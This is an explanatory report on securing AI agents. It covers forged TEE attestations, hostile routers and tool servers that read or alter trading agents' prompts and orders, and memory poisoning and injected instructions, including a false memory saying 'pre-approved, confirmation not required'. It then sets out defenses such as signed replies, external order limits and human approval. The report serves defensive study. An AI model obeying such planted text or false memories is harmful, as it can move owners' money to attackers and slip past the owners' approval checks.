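Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's GPUs can also produce attestations. An owner who sends a language-model agent to a remote machine would want to check both the main processor and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues tested these checks on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary software inside TDX. They forged the TDX attestation and presented a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's check while running without any protection. Someone with a stolen Intel key can therefore read an agent's prompts, including any price ceiling in them, without attacking the GPU.

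Secret Network, a blockchain for programs that work on private data, had an even more exposed design because all of its validators, the machines that process transactions, keep the same master key in their SGX enclaves. The WireTap researchers joined the project's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. In the TEE.fail work, Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to read a node's private key directly from its enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key without forging anything.

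Secret Labs, which develops the network, said after TEE.fail that neither data nor funds were at risk and that users didn't need to do anything. By then, according to the security firm Hacken, Secret Network had responded to WireTap by pausing new admissions, introducing a list of approved machines and replacing its secret seeds. These steps make it harder for a stranger to get a copy of the key, but an approved operator with an interposer would still be a threat.

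According to the Ritual engineer, when several machines run the same calculation, adding operators makes cheating harder, because one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result. But adding operators also makes a shared secret less safe, because any one of them can leak it. Likewise, if an owner gives a $740 ceiling to five copies of an agent on five servers, the copies can check each other's work, but the ceiling is only as safe as the least trustworthy server.

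### What the chipmakers promised

Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as flaws in its products. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no protection against tampering by someone with physical access, and that it wrote this in 2021. It did not plan to list the two earlier attacks in the public register of vulnerabilities, and its position did not change after TEE.fail. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope.

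Intel can't change the encryption method through a software update. It recommends an integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against redirected memory traffic. This mode helps against Battering RAM, but Intel doesn't offer it as a remedy for the two attacks that only observe memory traffic.

The chipmakers' position makes sense for a company that rents servers in a large cloud provider's guarded data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, notes that the cloud provider usually plays two roles. The customer trusts it as the owner of the hardware, to keep people with probes out of the building, but doesn't trust it as the operator of the software that manages the virtual machines. However, KU Leuven's researchers point out that maintenance staff or a government might still get access to the hardware.

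Companies' public statements could easily have led customers to expect protection against physical attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which reproduces an Ars Technica report, gives several examples. Nvidia advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Meta made a similar claim based on the Confidential Computing Consortium's description. Microsoft's marketing promoted TEEs without mentioning the exclusion of physical attacks.

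Many blockchain networks relied on protection against physical attacks, which the chipmakers had excluded. They admitted any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it was, so an operator could keep the server at home. Trading firms face the same risk when they run secret programs on somebody else's machine. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a service in which a trader uploads a private program for profiting from price differences (arbitrage) to a TEE that Flashbots operates. A block builder then sends the program confidential data. The trader fears that the operator will copy the strategy, and an ordinary attestation can't rule out that the operator has physical access to the machine.

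A buying agent running on the seller's server is the worst case, because the seller has both the strongest motive to read the agent's memory and physical access to the machine. After TEE.fail, the agent's owner shouldn't send a valuable secret to an Intel server in the seller's possession, even if its attestation passes every check.

### Proving who runs the machine

The owner can instead insist on a machine that a trustworthy organisation keeps locked up, but an ordinary attestation doesn't show who has the machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google published the start-up software for its protected virtual machines but didn't sign anything that tied their TDX attestations to its data centres. Someone could therefore run the same software in a basement and get an attestation that looked just like one from Google. Microsoft's Azure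 provides such a signature, but in a format that only works for Azure.

Four proposals try to supply the missing proof more generally.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes **Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)**, which uses the server's TPM security chip or a software version of one. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key, and the agent's TEE includes a hash of that key in its attestation. The owner sends fresh nonces to the TPM and the TEE, then compares their records of the software that started the machine. If the records disagree, the responses came from different machines. In the version for rented physical servers, the TPM also records the host's own software, so the owner can detect tampering with it.

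DCEA trusts the processor's own attestation, which is a problem after TEE.fail. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could forge an attestation that names the TPM key of a genuine cloud machine, then forward the owner's nonce to that machine. DCEA's limits on response times might expose the forwarding, but it seems safer to check the processor's identity as well.

Intel's proposed **Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE)** does check that identity. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a statement that a machine with a certain identifier belongs to a named owner. The machine's owner or a fleet manager signs the statement, not Intel. The verifier accepts the machine only if the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the statement. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so a cloud company can cancel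 the old statement by resetting a server before selling it.

**TEE Anchor** works in much the same way, but Sakurai designed it for processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and any organisation can issue the certificates. The organisation can also publish a list of machines it no longer vouches for. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for TDX and 5.5 for SGX. The Arm test used an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale. DCEA reports about 300 milliseconds for an answer from a software TPM and 550 from a physical one. All of these delays are tolerable for buying a machine part.

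POE and TEE Anchor can stop a seller who forges attestations with a key extracted from a server in the seller's own garage. Intel's certificate for the key identifies the chip it came from, and the seller can't alter the certificate. Every forged attestation therefore carries the identity of a chip that no cloud company has endorsed. But if a technician steals the key from one endorsed server inside a cloud, forgeries made with it anywhere will pass until somebody revokes the endorsement.

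**The Proof of Cloud Alliance** keeps a public registry that links each chip to the building where it runs. According to zkVerify (2025), a member, several members check and sign every entry, so the registry doesn't depend on one organisation's word. In practice, people have inspected the hardware in person, which is slow when a cloud has thousands of servers. The Ritual engineer found that the alliance's more automated levels weren't yet in operation and that outsiders couldn't query the registry.

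| Approach | What the agent's owner checks | Whom the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | A TPM's answer and the cloud company's certificate for it | The makers of the processor and TPM, and the cloud company for its certificates and physical security |
| POE | A signed statement of who owns the machine | Intel, the signer and the machine's owner |
| TEE Anchor | An organisation's certificate for the chip | The chipmaker and the organisation |
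| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A registry entry for the chip and its location | The chipmaker, the witnesses and a majority of the members |

None of these proofs tracks a machine continuously. In *Mind the Gap*, a workshop paper with the same title as the Flashbots post, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) warn that a corrupt data-centre operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building. With POE, the server would keep passing the check until the statement expired or the cloud company updated its records. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes for these statements, but Intel's tool defaults to five years, which seems much too long when an attacker needs about 15 minutes with the machine.

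A proof of ownership also protects the buyer only if the buyer can trust the named owner. The seller of the machine part could issue a truthful TEE Anchor certificate for its own server. The buyer should therefore decide in advance which organisations to accept, leaving out the seller and anyone the seller could bribe. In most trades, that means running the agent in a cloud whose operator has no stake in the price.

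The Ritual engineer found that every affected network that published a response either already had entry controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Azure automatically, while other machines need individual approval or a vote. Phala responded to WireTap by moving from SGX to TDX, which TEE.fail also breaks. It has since worked with the Proof of Cloud Alliance.

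### Attacks from inside the data centre

Restricting physical access helps less against an attack that needs only software. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. If a dishonest cloud employee did this to an endorsed server, the forged attestations would carry the identity of a genuine cloud machine and pass an ownership check.

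Host software can also spy on a protected program by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues studied such leaks in Intel TDX in *TDXRay* (2026). They note that most services exclude these attacks from their security promises and leave them to each application's developers. A proof of ownership doesn't help here either. DCEA could reveal that the host had started with altered software if the cloud company gave customers access to the TPM records needed.

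A lasting fix for the interposer attacks will need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues call for research into memory encryption that is no longer deterministic but still works for large amounts of memory. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which Flashbots launched, is more ambitious and aims for openly designed chips that resist attackers with physical access. One of its projects, expected to take four years, would regenerate the signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy.

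## AI trading agents behind a hostile intermediary

Attestation and guarded hardware protect the machine that runs an agent, but even an agent on its owner's locked computer gets prices and news from other companies, usually rents its language model from one, and sends its orders to a broker. These companies don't have to break in, because the agent sends them readable text as part of its normal work. Real money is already at stake. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026.

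### Who sees the plain text

Suppose an agent holds 300 shares of a company and has to decide whether to keep them.

1. The agent's software asks a tool server for the latest price and news. A tool server is a program that answers requests from language-model agents, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Its operator can read the request and choose the answer.
2. The software loads notes about earlier trades from a database. Anyone who can write to the database can change what the agent remembers.
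3. The software combines its instructions, the holding, the notes and the news into a prompt for the model. Many agents send it through a router (also called a relay), a service that forwards requests to models from several companies. The router and the model's provider can both read the whole prompt.
4. The model replies with a tool call, a short machine-readable command such as "sell 300 shares". The router can read the reply and change it.
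5. The software sends the order to the broker, which carries it out and returns a confirmation. The software saves the confirmation for the next decision.

Encryption can protect every connection in this chain, but only as far as the next party. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router ends the agent's encrypted session and opens a new one to the model's provider, so prompts, replies and tool results exist in plain text inside the router. Relay attacks on attested connections have to trick the owner into accepting a false endpoint, whereas the owner chooses the router, perhaps for a lower price or for a model that isn't available in their region. Routers are also common among coding agents. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of New API, an open-source program for running a router.

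### Guessing the plan from tool calls

A tool server sees less than a router, because it receives only the agent's requests to its own tools. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a curious operator could learn from these requests while answering them correctly. The test used ToolACE, a collection of simulated conversations, 1,043 of which involve tool calls. For each call, a language model considered the tool's purpose, the agent's inputs and the tool's output. It then combined these clues to guess what the user wanted.

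Three other models judged whether the guess matched the user's original request. On average, 85.5 percent of Gemini 2.5's guesses matched, compared with 73.2 percent for Qwen3, the weakest of the six models tested. In a finance example, an agent fetched a bank's quarterly report, calculated the bank's profitability and checked its credit risk. The model correctly guessed that the user was considering an investment.

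The conversations weren't specifically about trading, and Yao and colleagues didn't measure financial loss. A loss could still occur if an agent looked up a thinly traded share, its own cash balance and the cost of a 5,000-share order, because the tool server's operator could buy the shares first and sell them to the agent at a higher price.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the agent could send decoy requests, but they didn't test this. An agent that researched ten shares for every one it bought would hide its choice fairly well, but it would have to do ten times as much research. Decoys would be useless against a router, which can read the agent's instructions directly, including any price ceiling.

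### Routers that change the reply

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 live routers for *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 and found the other 400, which were free, in public communities. Nine routers inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used cloud-service credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed. Two attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could easily miss them.

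A router like this could change a trading agent's "sell 30 shares" to "sell 300 shares", or replace the address that should receive a payment. The agent's software would carry out the altered command, because it can't distinguish the model's output from the router's changes. Liu and colleagues found that no provider gave customers a cryptographic way to check that a reply had arrived unchanged.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), screened 3,332 replies from relays selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and found no malicious insertions. The researchers chose 20 services with English websites and ordinary payment methods, and sent harmless requests that contained no credentials to steal. Liu and colleagues had included many free services and planted valuable bait, which probably explains much of the difference.

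The 20 relays had other problems. In the first round of tests, four returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the excess. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the other ten, although a gap of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41 percent of the test questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly.

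Wu and colleagues can't tell whether such a relay substituted a weaker model or altered the request in some other way. Their test can also miss a partial swap. When they simulated a relay that used the cheaper GPT-6 Luna to answer a quarter of the questions meant for GPT-6 Astra, the test detected the swap in only 4 percent of runs.

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, such as a news analyst, a risk manager and a trader, which gives an attacker more messages to alter. In 2025 Pengfei He and colleagues described Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack that intercepts the messages sent to one agent in a team. The attacker's language model then writes instructions that steer that agent, and through it the whole team. The researchers tested the attack on general reasoning and programming tasks, so its effect on trades is unknown.

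### Matching false prices and posts

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced the agent's entire view of the market. They replayed a month of US share prices to agents that started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. Without interference, an agent that chose its own tools gained 7.81 percent.

In the attack, the agent's tool server worked normally until a set date. It then replaced real prices and real posts from X and Reddit with invented ones that were consistent with each other.

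| Date | False prices | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Microsoft falls 61% to $200, Apple falls 60% to $100 | Spent 78% of its cash on 5 Microsoft and 9 Apple shares |
| 23 October | Microsoft rises to $520.54, Apple to $258.45 | Sold everything to lock in the profit |
| 24 October | Prices stay high | Did nothing, because it wrongly believed it still held the Apple shares |

At the false prices, the shares cost $1,900 and sold for about $4,929. But a 61 percent fall to $200 implies that Microsoft had really been trading at about $513, so nearly all of the profit existed only in the invented data. If the agent had checked X and Reddit, it would have found posts confirming the crash, because the same server supplied them. A single price from outside the server would have exposed the fraud. The example follows one agent for three days, so it shows that the attack can work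 but not how often.

Yan and colleagues also tested an agent with false news but real prices. It gained 5.26 percent over the month, compared with 11.59 percent for the same agent with real news. A single month without trading fees is weak evidence of the effect's usual size, although the difference here looks large.

### False memories

An attacker who changes an agent's stored data does not need to be present when the agent later trades. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose agents together managed more than $25 million. They began with a simple attack, a reply on X that asked an agent to send some ether, Ethereum's currency, to "my other account". The agent did so on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network, with real money.

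Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it stopped this attack. Patlan and colleagues then targeted the agent's memory, which it shares across all the platforms it uses.

1. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sent a message with an invented conversation in the format that ElizaOS uses for its history. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers.
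2. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message.
3. On X, another user asked the agent to transfer ether. The agent loaded its history, found the invented conversation and sent the ether to the attacker's address.

This transfer took place on a test network. The user's request in step 3 was genuine, so a filter for suspicious requests would have had nothing to find.

To measure how often such attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built simulated blockchain tasks and tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions hidden in tool results almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded in 55.1 percent of cases against the most advanced model. All four models are now old. The test also gave the model the false memory directly, so the success rate doesn't account for the difficulty of planting it.

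Training the model helped far more than putting warnings in the prompt. After Patlan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples of false memories, the attack's success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent. The evaluation covered only one-step tasks, and it isn't clear how well the training would work against an attacker who knew about it and wrote different memories.

False records of an agent's holdings can cost even more than false instructions. Yan and colleagues gave an agent with a fixed routine false records showing that it always owned a certain stock, so it kept selling, as was reasonable for those holdings. Because its account allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), it owed more and more shares while their price rose, and the account fell from $5,000 to $1,928.82.

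### False news and injected instructions

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, consider a much weaker attacker, who can only publish a post and hope that the agent's news feed picks it up. An intermediary can insert the same text into the feed directly.

Wang and Saxena's main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model chosen for its speed and low price. The agent received news and market data for 15 US stocks, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold and how many shares to trade. They recorded its normal decision for each stock, added one piece of attack text and checked whether the action or the number of shares changed. In 150 control runs without attack text, the decision never changed.

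Some of the attack texts were injected instructions, which told the agent to ignore its rules or claimed authority over it. Others were false information, such as a report that the company's chief executive had been arrested overnight. The false information changed the decision in 61.7 percent of 3,750 runs, and the instructions in 13.8 percent of 3,000. The rate for instructions rises to 16.2 percent without those that tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have.

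| False information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One invented fact | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same claim from several invented sources | 61.6% |
| A selective set of indicators | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that the mood has changed | 50.7% |

This is probably because the agent's job is to act on news. An order to ignore its rules conflicts with that job, while a false report of an arrest is the kind of input it's supposed to use. The arrest report and another saying that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue changed the decision for every stock in every run. In a test on three stocks, adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't weaken these attacks.

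In a small test on one stock, removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100 percent to zero, although the claim stayed the same. A filter can't simply delete such wording, because real breaking news uses it too.

### What the agent was about to do

Invented technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12 percent when it had been about to buy. False indicators can give an agent a reason to trade when it has none, but they have much less effect when its real indicators already favour buying. Invented facts changed 69 percent of planned holds and every planned purchase.

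This makes a router more dangerous than someone posting on X, because the router can read the agent's prompt, predict its next decision and choose false text accordingly. However, the agent had only one normal decision for each stock on the test day, which was to hold ten stocks and buy five. Some of the apparent effect of the agent's plan may therefore come from differences between the stocks. For instance, the agent had planned to hold Microsoft, yet false information changed only 34 percent of its decisions on that stock.

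Agents that already owned the stock had been about to sell anyway, so selling after a false report didn't count as a successful attack. None of these agents changed its decision, but that doesn't show they were immune.

Stronger models were somewhat more resistant. On five of the strongest attacks, the success rate was 65 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 44 percent for GPT-4o and 45 percent for GPT-5. GPT-4o ignored false indicators that contradicted its other data, but invented facts still changed 93 percent of its decisions. A relay that secretly substitutes a cheaper model could remove this partial protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack when a label marked the text as adversarial, but changed 46 percent of its decisions when the same text looked like an ordinary headline. The 62 percent average comes from labelled text, so it may be too low.

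Wang and Saxena estimated the financial effect by replaying two months of prices for six stocks. Each agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. A single false item changed the final balance by $125 or less on average. Repeated good news left the agents $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one stock rose sharply, and repeated bad news left them $309 worse off. An attacker with capital could gain more than these amounts by trading first, because each false item in the good-news campaign produced about $16,000 of orders in a direction the attacker knew beforehand. Wang and Saxena didn't test in the replay whether this would be profitable.

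### Why the success rates differ

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave newer models a position of 300 shares and a headline about an investigation by the SEC, the US markets regulator. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. These rates are higher than the 62 percent in the other experiment partly because the agents already owned shares they could sell and every attack used concrete bad news. This experiment also counted sales rather than changed decisions. Luna never traded without a headline, so the headline clearly caused its sales, but DeepSeek sometimes sold after a price fall alone.

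The same models were also tested on hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000 a fake press release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they received a version of it. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. When given this tweet, DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of cases and Gemini in 96 percent, while Luna nearly always waited for confirmation. Gemini's figure comes from a version that said "the President". When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases and usually recognised the old hoax, which won't help it with a new one.

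The injected instructions behind the 14 percent figure were fixed texts that nobody had refined against the agent, so the figure doesn't show that injected instructions are harmless in general. Wang and Saxena cite adaptive attacks on general-purpose agents that succeeded in 63 percent of cases against GPT-5.4 and 93 percent against Gemini 3 Pro.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Result | Setting |
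|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, false news | One item in the news feed | 62% of decisions changed | Past market data |
| Wang and Saxena, SEC headline | One item in the news feed | 77% to 100% of decisions were sales | Invented market data |
| Yan and colleagues, false prices and posts | The tool server | Bought in a fake crash and sold in a fake recovery | Past market data, one example |
| Patlan and colleagues, false memories | The agent's memory | 55% success against the most advanced model | Simulated blockchain |
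| Patlan and colleagues, reply on X | One public message | The agent sent ether | Live Ethereum network |
| Liu and colleagues, routers | Every prompt and reply | 9 of 428 inserted malicious code | Live services |

The percentages therefore don't rank the attacks by danger. An attacker needs much more access to control a tool server or router than to write a post, but can then try a different text for every decision the agent makes. The live router tests also measure how many operators behave badly, while the laboratory tests measure what happens once one does.

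### Signed replies and signed prices

An owner can avoid the router by connecting directly to the model's provider, which may cost more. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) whose attestation the client checks before sending it anything. This would hide prompts from the router's operator, but an operator with physical access to the machine might be able to forge the attestation.

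If the provider signed each reply together with a hash of the prompt it had received, the agent's software could detect a router changing "sell 30" to "sell 300". The router could still read the prompt and the reply, so signatures wouldn't hide a price ceiling.

Exchanges could sign prices in the same way. Each signature would cover the share's name, the price and the time, and the agent's software would check it before showing the price to the model. A dishonest tool server couldn't then forge a $200 quote for Microsoft. It could deliver an old quote, but an agent running on its owner's machine has a trustworthy clock and can reject anything more than a few seconds old. The server could also withhold quotes, but if the exchange numbered them, the software could detect the gaps.

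The software can't leave this check to the model, because a dishonest tool server could write "signature valid" next to a false price.

News is harder to protect, because a signature shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims signed by the company concerned, such as official filings, but they didn't test the idea. The Emulex hoax came through a press-release service and the White House hoax through a real news agency's account, so an agent that checked only the source would probably have accepted both. The rule would make an agent slow to react to true news, which often appears before any official statement, though this would matter little to an owner who doesn't depend on speed.

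### Independent sources

Requiring a second source helps only if the attacker doesn't also control it. In the Microsoft example, the price and the posts looked like separate sources but came through one server. The agent's software should reach its second source over a different connection, through a different company, and compare the two sources itself.

Adding agents to a trading team doesn't add independent evidence if they all read the same news feed. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena compared several ways of organising agents that shared a feed. When three analysts reported to a fourth agent, which summarised their views for the trader, the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 9 percent, because the summary made the trader more cautious. When the analysts debated each other, the rate was 74 percent, apparently because the debate turned one false report into a consensus.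 An attacker who could rewrite the summary, as in Agent-in-the-Middle, might undo the benefit of summarising.

Published designs rarely include such checks. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both recorded where its news came from and required a second source to confirm it.

### Order limits outside the model

An order limit works even when the agent believes everything the attacker tells it. The owner might forbid any order above $1,000, any short selling and any further trading after a 3 percent loss. The broker or a separate program has to enforce these rules using its own record of prices and holdings. A limit in the prompt relies on the agent to apply it, and the agent whose account fell to $1,928.82 had a false record of its holdings. A broker that refused short sales would have stopped its losses from growing. Wang and Saxena found that none of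 the seven systems in their review with released code enforced a limit on losses or position size outside the model.

They also tested limits in a simulated market with a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with probabilities taken from the experiments on real models. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100. The table gives the average maximum price fall with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek in two scenarios, a fake headline and a crash that began elsewhere.

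| Control | Fake headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Limits on position and losses | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall, without waiting for a model to respond. It worked in both situations, while the second source helped only against false news. The halt also triggered without a crash, stopping the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour and the Gemini agents, which traded more, 2.4 times.

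A loss limit should stop the agent from trading instead of making it sell. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed the price down, which triggered more sales. This result depends on many similar agents trading in a small market, and nobody has tested these controls on a live exchange.

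Limits also don't get the owner a good price, because a router can still reveal the $740 ceiling to the seller.

### Human approval

If an owner wants to approve every trade, the model shouldn't be responsible for requesting that approval. Patlan and colleagues told their agents to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. The most persuasive false memories often got past this rule, including one with the claim that the action was "pre-approved, confirmation not required". Such a memory would have no effect on a wallet program that signs only after the owner presses a button.

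The owner also needs reliable information. If the approval screen takes its prices from the compromised tool server, the owner will see Microsoft at $200 and may well approve the purchase. The screen should show the order exactly as the broker or wallet will carry it out, with the recipient's address and a price from a separate source.

Approving every trade takes time, and many users of AI agents already let them act without asking. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoy services and, in the traffic other people sent through them, counted 401 sessions of the coding agent Codex already running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval. An owner who wants fewer interruptions could let the broker approve small orders automatically and ask only about large ones. The broker would then have to add up the small orders, because an attacker could otherwise split one $10,000 purchase into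 a hundred purchases of $100.

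## Selling an invention through sealed AI agents

Unlike the buyer of a machine part, who only has to hide a price ceiling, an inventor selling an idea also has to hide the idea itself, because anyone who has seen it already has it.

### Arrow's disclosure problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose an inventor offers a steel company a cheaper hardening method for $700,000. The company won't pay for a method it can't examine. If the inventor explains the method first, the company can decline the offer and use it anyway.

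Patents and contracts help, but Arrow thought they could never protect information completely. Using an idea reveals part of it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is legally hard to define where one idea ends and a similar one begins. For example, if tests show that a certain metal resists heat, a rival who then tests related metals is using the discovery without copying it. A buyer could instead pay the average value of similar past ideas, but then an inventor with an unusually good method would get too little, and the buyer would overpay for a poor one.

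The problem would disappear if the buyer could inspect the idea and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace in which language-model agents read information before deciding whether to buy it, and forgot what they didn't buy. Inspection improved the buyers' results, but the sellers had to trust the marketplace to erase the information that wasn't bought.

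Game theory normally assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) adds an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories, and the other players can see that someone has taken it. In one example, a US agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay without checking the list, but once it has checked the list, it has no reason to pay. The sale becomes possible if the KGB can commit to forgetting the list unless it pays.

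The commitment to forget is worthless unless the seller can verify that it was kept. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and ordinary software could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun therefore suggest running the buyer's agent in a TEE.

### Two agents in one enclave

In 2025 Matthew Stephenson and colleagues proposed a full procedure for such a sale. They called it an NDAI agreement, after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that companies sign before sharing secrets. Bottazzi and Park describe how it works:

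1. The inventor and the buyer each delegate the negotiation to an AI agent inside the same TEE. The inventor's agent has the invention, and the buyer's agent has a budget.
2. The inventor's agent explains the invention. The buyer's agent assesses it and makes an offer.
3. If the agents agree, the program releases the invention and the payment together.
4. If they don't, the program deletes the whole negotiation, and the buyer learns only that there was no deal.

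The inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know what to ask. Someone looking for a forklift might get proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel and still receive an elephant. The proven fact can also be valuable in itself, because a rival who learns that a certain result is possible can stop wasting time on dead ends.

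If the buyer runs the machine, it is hard to ensure that the invention and the payment are released together, because the buyer could let the invention out and then block the payment order on its way to the bank. One safeguard is for the buyer to deposit the money with a third party beforehand, and for the program to withhold the invention until that party confirms that the inventor has been paid.

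Even a refusal can reveal details of the invention. A buyer could tell its agent to refuse immediately if the hardening method uses nickel, and after an hour if it doesn't. The program can prevent this by always announcing the result at a fixed time. It also has to run only once, because a buyer who can fork the negotiation could test a different question on each copy.

### What each side gains

Stephenson and colleagues use ω for what the invention is worth if the buyer invests in it. Without the buyer, the inventor could still earn a fraction α₀ of ω. Suppose ω is $1 million and α₀ is 0.4.

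Without a TEE, the inventor expects the buyer to take the idea and so keeps it secret. The inventor earns $400,000 alone and the buyer earns nothing. With a TEE, the inventor can reveal everything, and the deal creates an extra $600,000. The model assumes that the two sides split this gain equally, so the inventor gets

α₀·ω + (1 − α₀)·ω/2 = (1 + α₀)/2 · ω

| | Inventor | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Without a TEE | α₀·ω = $400,000 | $0 |
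| With a TEE | (1 + α₀)/2 · ω = $700,000 | (1 − α₀)/2 · ω = $300,000 |

The TEE is most useful to inventors who can do little with their ideas alone. An inventor's share of the value rises from 0 to 50 percent if α₀ is 0, but only from 90 to 95 percent if α₀ is 0.9.

These figures assume both agents bargain perfectly. Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that misses the right price by a random amount. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses and neither side loses anything it had before. If it offers too much, the budget limits the overpayment. In one example, the invention is equally likely to be worth anything up to $1 million, and the right price is 60 percent of its value. Without a budget limit, the buyer still gains on average as long as the agent's errors stay below $400,000 in either direction. With a budget of $600,000, that limit rises to $600,000.

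This result is less reassuring when the inventor can cause the errors. An inventor who knows which false claims or injected instructions make the buyer's agent overpay can push every error toward a higher price, so the buyer could lose its whole budget.

### How valuable a secret can be

The TEE's operator might steal the invention if it is valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among several independent TEE providers, so that at least *k* of them must collude to recover it.

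Suppose each provider's breach has a probability *p* of coming to light, independently of the others. The conspirators escape only if nobody notices any of the *k* breaches, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In that case each gets an equal share of the invention, ω/*k*. Otherwise each pays a penalty *C*. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as

(1 − *p*)^*k* · ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) · *C*

Solving for ω gives the most valuable invention that the arrangement can protect:

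ω ≤ *k* · *C* · (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *k* = 3, *p* = 0.2 and *C* = $1 million, the conspirators escape with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and get caught with probability 0.488. The limit is 3 · $1 million · 0.488/0.512, or about $2.86 million. At that value, each conspirator's expected gain and expected penalty are both $488,000.

| Providers that must collude | Chance that all escape | Most valuable invention protected |
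|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $250,000 |
| 2 | 64% | $1.13 million |
| 3 | 51% | $2.86 million |
| 4 | 41% | $5.77 million |
| 5 | 33% | $10.26 million |

The paper's final formula is correct, but an intermediate inequality doesn't match it. The left side of the inequality has 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance of getting caught, where it should have the chance of escaping. As printed, it would give a limit of *k*·*C*, or $3 million in this example, whatever the chance of detection.

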